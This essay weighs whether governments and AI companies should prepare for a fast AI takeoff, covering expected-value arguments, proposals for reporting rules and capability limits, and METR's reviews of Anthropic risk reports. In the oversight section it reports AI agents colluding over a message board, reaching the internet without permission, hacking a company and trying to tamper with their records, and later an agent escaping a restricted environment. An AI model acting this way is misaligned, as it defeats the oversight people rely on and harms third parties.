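Some philosophers have reached a similar position. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* evaluates recent academic criticism of the intelligence explosion and concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. It also defends as credible the idea that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety. This is an even weaker claim than that a fast takeoff will happen. It would be true if self-improvement enabled a model to help someone build a biological weapon in June when it could not in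 March, even if the model was not superhuman at nearly everything.

### Acting on a low probability

Nobody needs to believe that their house will burn down before buying a smoke alarm. What matters is how likely the fire is, how bad it would be, how much the alarm would help and what it costs. The same goes for a fast takeoff. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of a fast takeoff × chance that it ends in disaster × share of that risk removed × cost of the disaster > cost of the precaution

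Suppose one fast takeoff in ten would end in a disaster costing $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. A government is considering two precautions. Reporting rules for AI companies would cost $1 billion and remove 5% of the risk. A year's pause in AI development would cost $1 trillion in delayed benefits and halve the risk. All these numbers are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Benefit if the chance of a fast takeoff is 2% | Worth its cost if the chance is above |
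|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| A year's pause | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 20% |

An official who is 98% sure that there won't be a fast takeoff should still support the reporting rules but oppose the pause. So a sceptic who has shown that a fast takeoff is improbable hasn't yet shown that we can ignore it. Anyone who proposes a particular precaution has to show more than that a fast takeoff is possible. For the pause, they have to show that it would halve the risk and cost only $1 trillion.

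Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the best choice, but it is riskier when events move quickly. If a law takes two years to pass and a takeoff lasts eight months, a legislature that waits for the takeoff to begin will pass its law 16 months after the takeoff ends.

### Tiny probabilities and costly precautions

A well-known weakness of the calculation is that, with enough at stake, any probability above zero seems to justify any precaution. If the disaster is ten times as bad, both thresholds fall by a factor of ten, and there is no limit to how bad someone can say a disaster would be.

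In 2007 Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and says he will use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to outweigh it, so you should hand over your wallet according to the calculation.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some floor. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a floor of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men don't worry about that risk. But a floor lets people divide a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore. If a company carried out a thousand training runs, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a disaster, it could ignore the risk from each run and still face a total risk of nearly 5%.

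Perhaps a better response is that, when probabilities are that small, we can't tell whether an action makes a catastrophe more or less likely. If there is one chance in a trillion that some AI regulation prevents a catastrophe, there may also be one chance in a trillion that it causes one, for example by leaving a less careful government in the lead. Multiplying by trillions of future lives doesn't help when we don't know whether the expected effect is good or bad.

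This objection works well against people who argue only that nobody has ruled out a fast takeoff and that everything is at stake, but not against someone who gives reasons for a probability of 2% or 10%. We routinely spend money on less likely dangers, so the sceptic would have to dispute that estimate.

The other main objection is that precautions do harm too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything not proved safe, forbids every option, because regulating also carries risks. A pause in AI development could delay life-saving medical treatments. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favours.

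A precaution can also fail because only some people take it. If the most careful company pauses and its rivals don't, a less careful company may build superhuman AI first. The case for one company pausing alone is therefore separate from the case for an agreement among all the leading companies.

### Preparing without being sure

Chan and colleagues argue that the stakes justify preparing for an intelligence explosion, though they don't claim that one is coming and describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think an explosion would add to the dangers of AI because society would have less time to adapt, people could lose oversight of the research, and whoever controlled the best systems might escape the usual checks on power.

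They illustrate the time problem with a virus. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. On oversight, they can cite an incident involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had given cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This happened without a fast takeoff, but it makes it harder to argue that the chance of a fast takeoff going badly is close to zero.

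Because policymaking is slower than an intelligence explosion would be, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They suggest considering:

- standard reports from companies on how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve;
- outside auditors who test models before companies use them internally, or who work inside the companies;
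- conditions for continuing automated research, such as adequate monitoring, or a limit on how much capabilities can increase in a given time;
- ways to check whether companies and countries are keeping an agreement to slow down;
- emergency plans and war games.

The reporting proposals are the easiest to defend, because they would also help settle whether a fast takeoff is likely. To estimate the returns to research effort properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu had to rely on one press report about one company for some of these data. Sceptics who are confident that chips will be a bottleneck should want the data published as much as anyone.

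Limits on capabilities are much harder to justify in advance. Chan and colleagues list reasons why the dangers might not materialise even if AI improved very quickly. AI might be superhuman in only a few fields for a long time, experiments and supply chains might hold back new technology, and AI might also speed up safety work. These are good reasons to keep these limits in reserve, with some agreement about what evidence would trigger them.

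In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, including some of the AI industry's strongest critics, whose main proposal is to slow AI down.

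They are just as critical of people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They think slowing down can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake can do harm, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. When the claim that AI will cure diseases is met with the reply that clinical trials take years, their next question is whether trials could be made faster without making them less safe.

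Kapoor and colleagues favour many defences at once and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and it is useful whatever the forecast. A country that can make vaccines quickly is better off whether AI takes eight months or thirty years to become superhuman, and even if the next dangerous virus has nothing to do with AI. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is extremely unlikely can therefore support resilience without changing their mind.

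But resilience takes time to build, and their own argument that institutions change slowly is a reason to worry about a fast takeoff. If AI became far better than any expert within eight months, hospitals and courts would have only those eight months to adjust. Slow institutions might limit how quickly companies could deploy AI across the economy, but they wouldn't necessarily slow down an attacker, who doesn't need a hospital's approval. This is a reason to start building resilience now, which both Kapoor and colleagues and Chan and colleagues support.

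The two groups differ more on how close AI is to doing research alone. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Kapoor and colleagues had expert reviewers judge papers by leading AI agents, and the reviewers unambiguously rejected them. Kapoor's group sees a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and plans to repeat the test regularly. If agents began to pass it, that would be a useful early warning even for people who doubt the benchmarks.

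### What developers have had to show

Anthropic has taken on the most concrete practical burden of proof so far. It publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are safe enough, and METR has reviewed several of them.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

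METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field since its release. The revised version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, keeps this verdict on the report. Anthropic therefore hadn't met its burden of proof, even though its conclusion was right as far as METR could tell.

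If reviewers accept a weak argument because its conclusion happens to be true, the company can reuse the argument for the next model, even if the conclusion is false for that model.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold if its overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of its August 2026 report, the company described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an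 acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was writing in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thought it had already met.

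Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic couldn't show that it is below the threshold, and its critics couldn't show that it is above. Whether the company has to act therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. For a warning threshold, it makes more sense to put the burden on the company, because it holds the evidence and because a false alarm leads to some extra safety work, while missing a real one could be far worse.

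Holding the evidence also lets a company decide who sees it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed another part of the August report for METR using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a burden of proof is less useful to the public when the party that bears it can block the verdict's publication. Anthropic redacted the later assessment of its research speed much more heavily, and METR reports that the company said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers. If that is the real reason, it is a fair one, but it means Anthropic can't fully prove its case in public without making the race faster.

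On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed putting a similar burden on every leading developer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on the limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

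Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They report that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

The proposal puts the burden of proof where the ladder example would, on the person who wants somebody to climb. But a burden of proof works in court because the law also settles who judges the evidence, how much is enough and what happens to a party that falls short. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way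 of saying that there are no limits. That goes a little too far, because a company that accepted the principle in public would find it awkward to ignore. But without a judge or a standard, each company would decide for itself whether it had met the burden.

A fast takeoff would strain even a well-designed review process. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so an eight-month takeoff would leave time for only three such assessments in a row. If models passed a new limit every month, either companies would have to wait for reviewers, which would slow the takeoff, or reviewers would have to decide on much less evidence than METR had.
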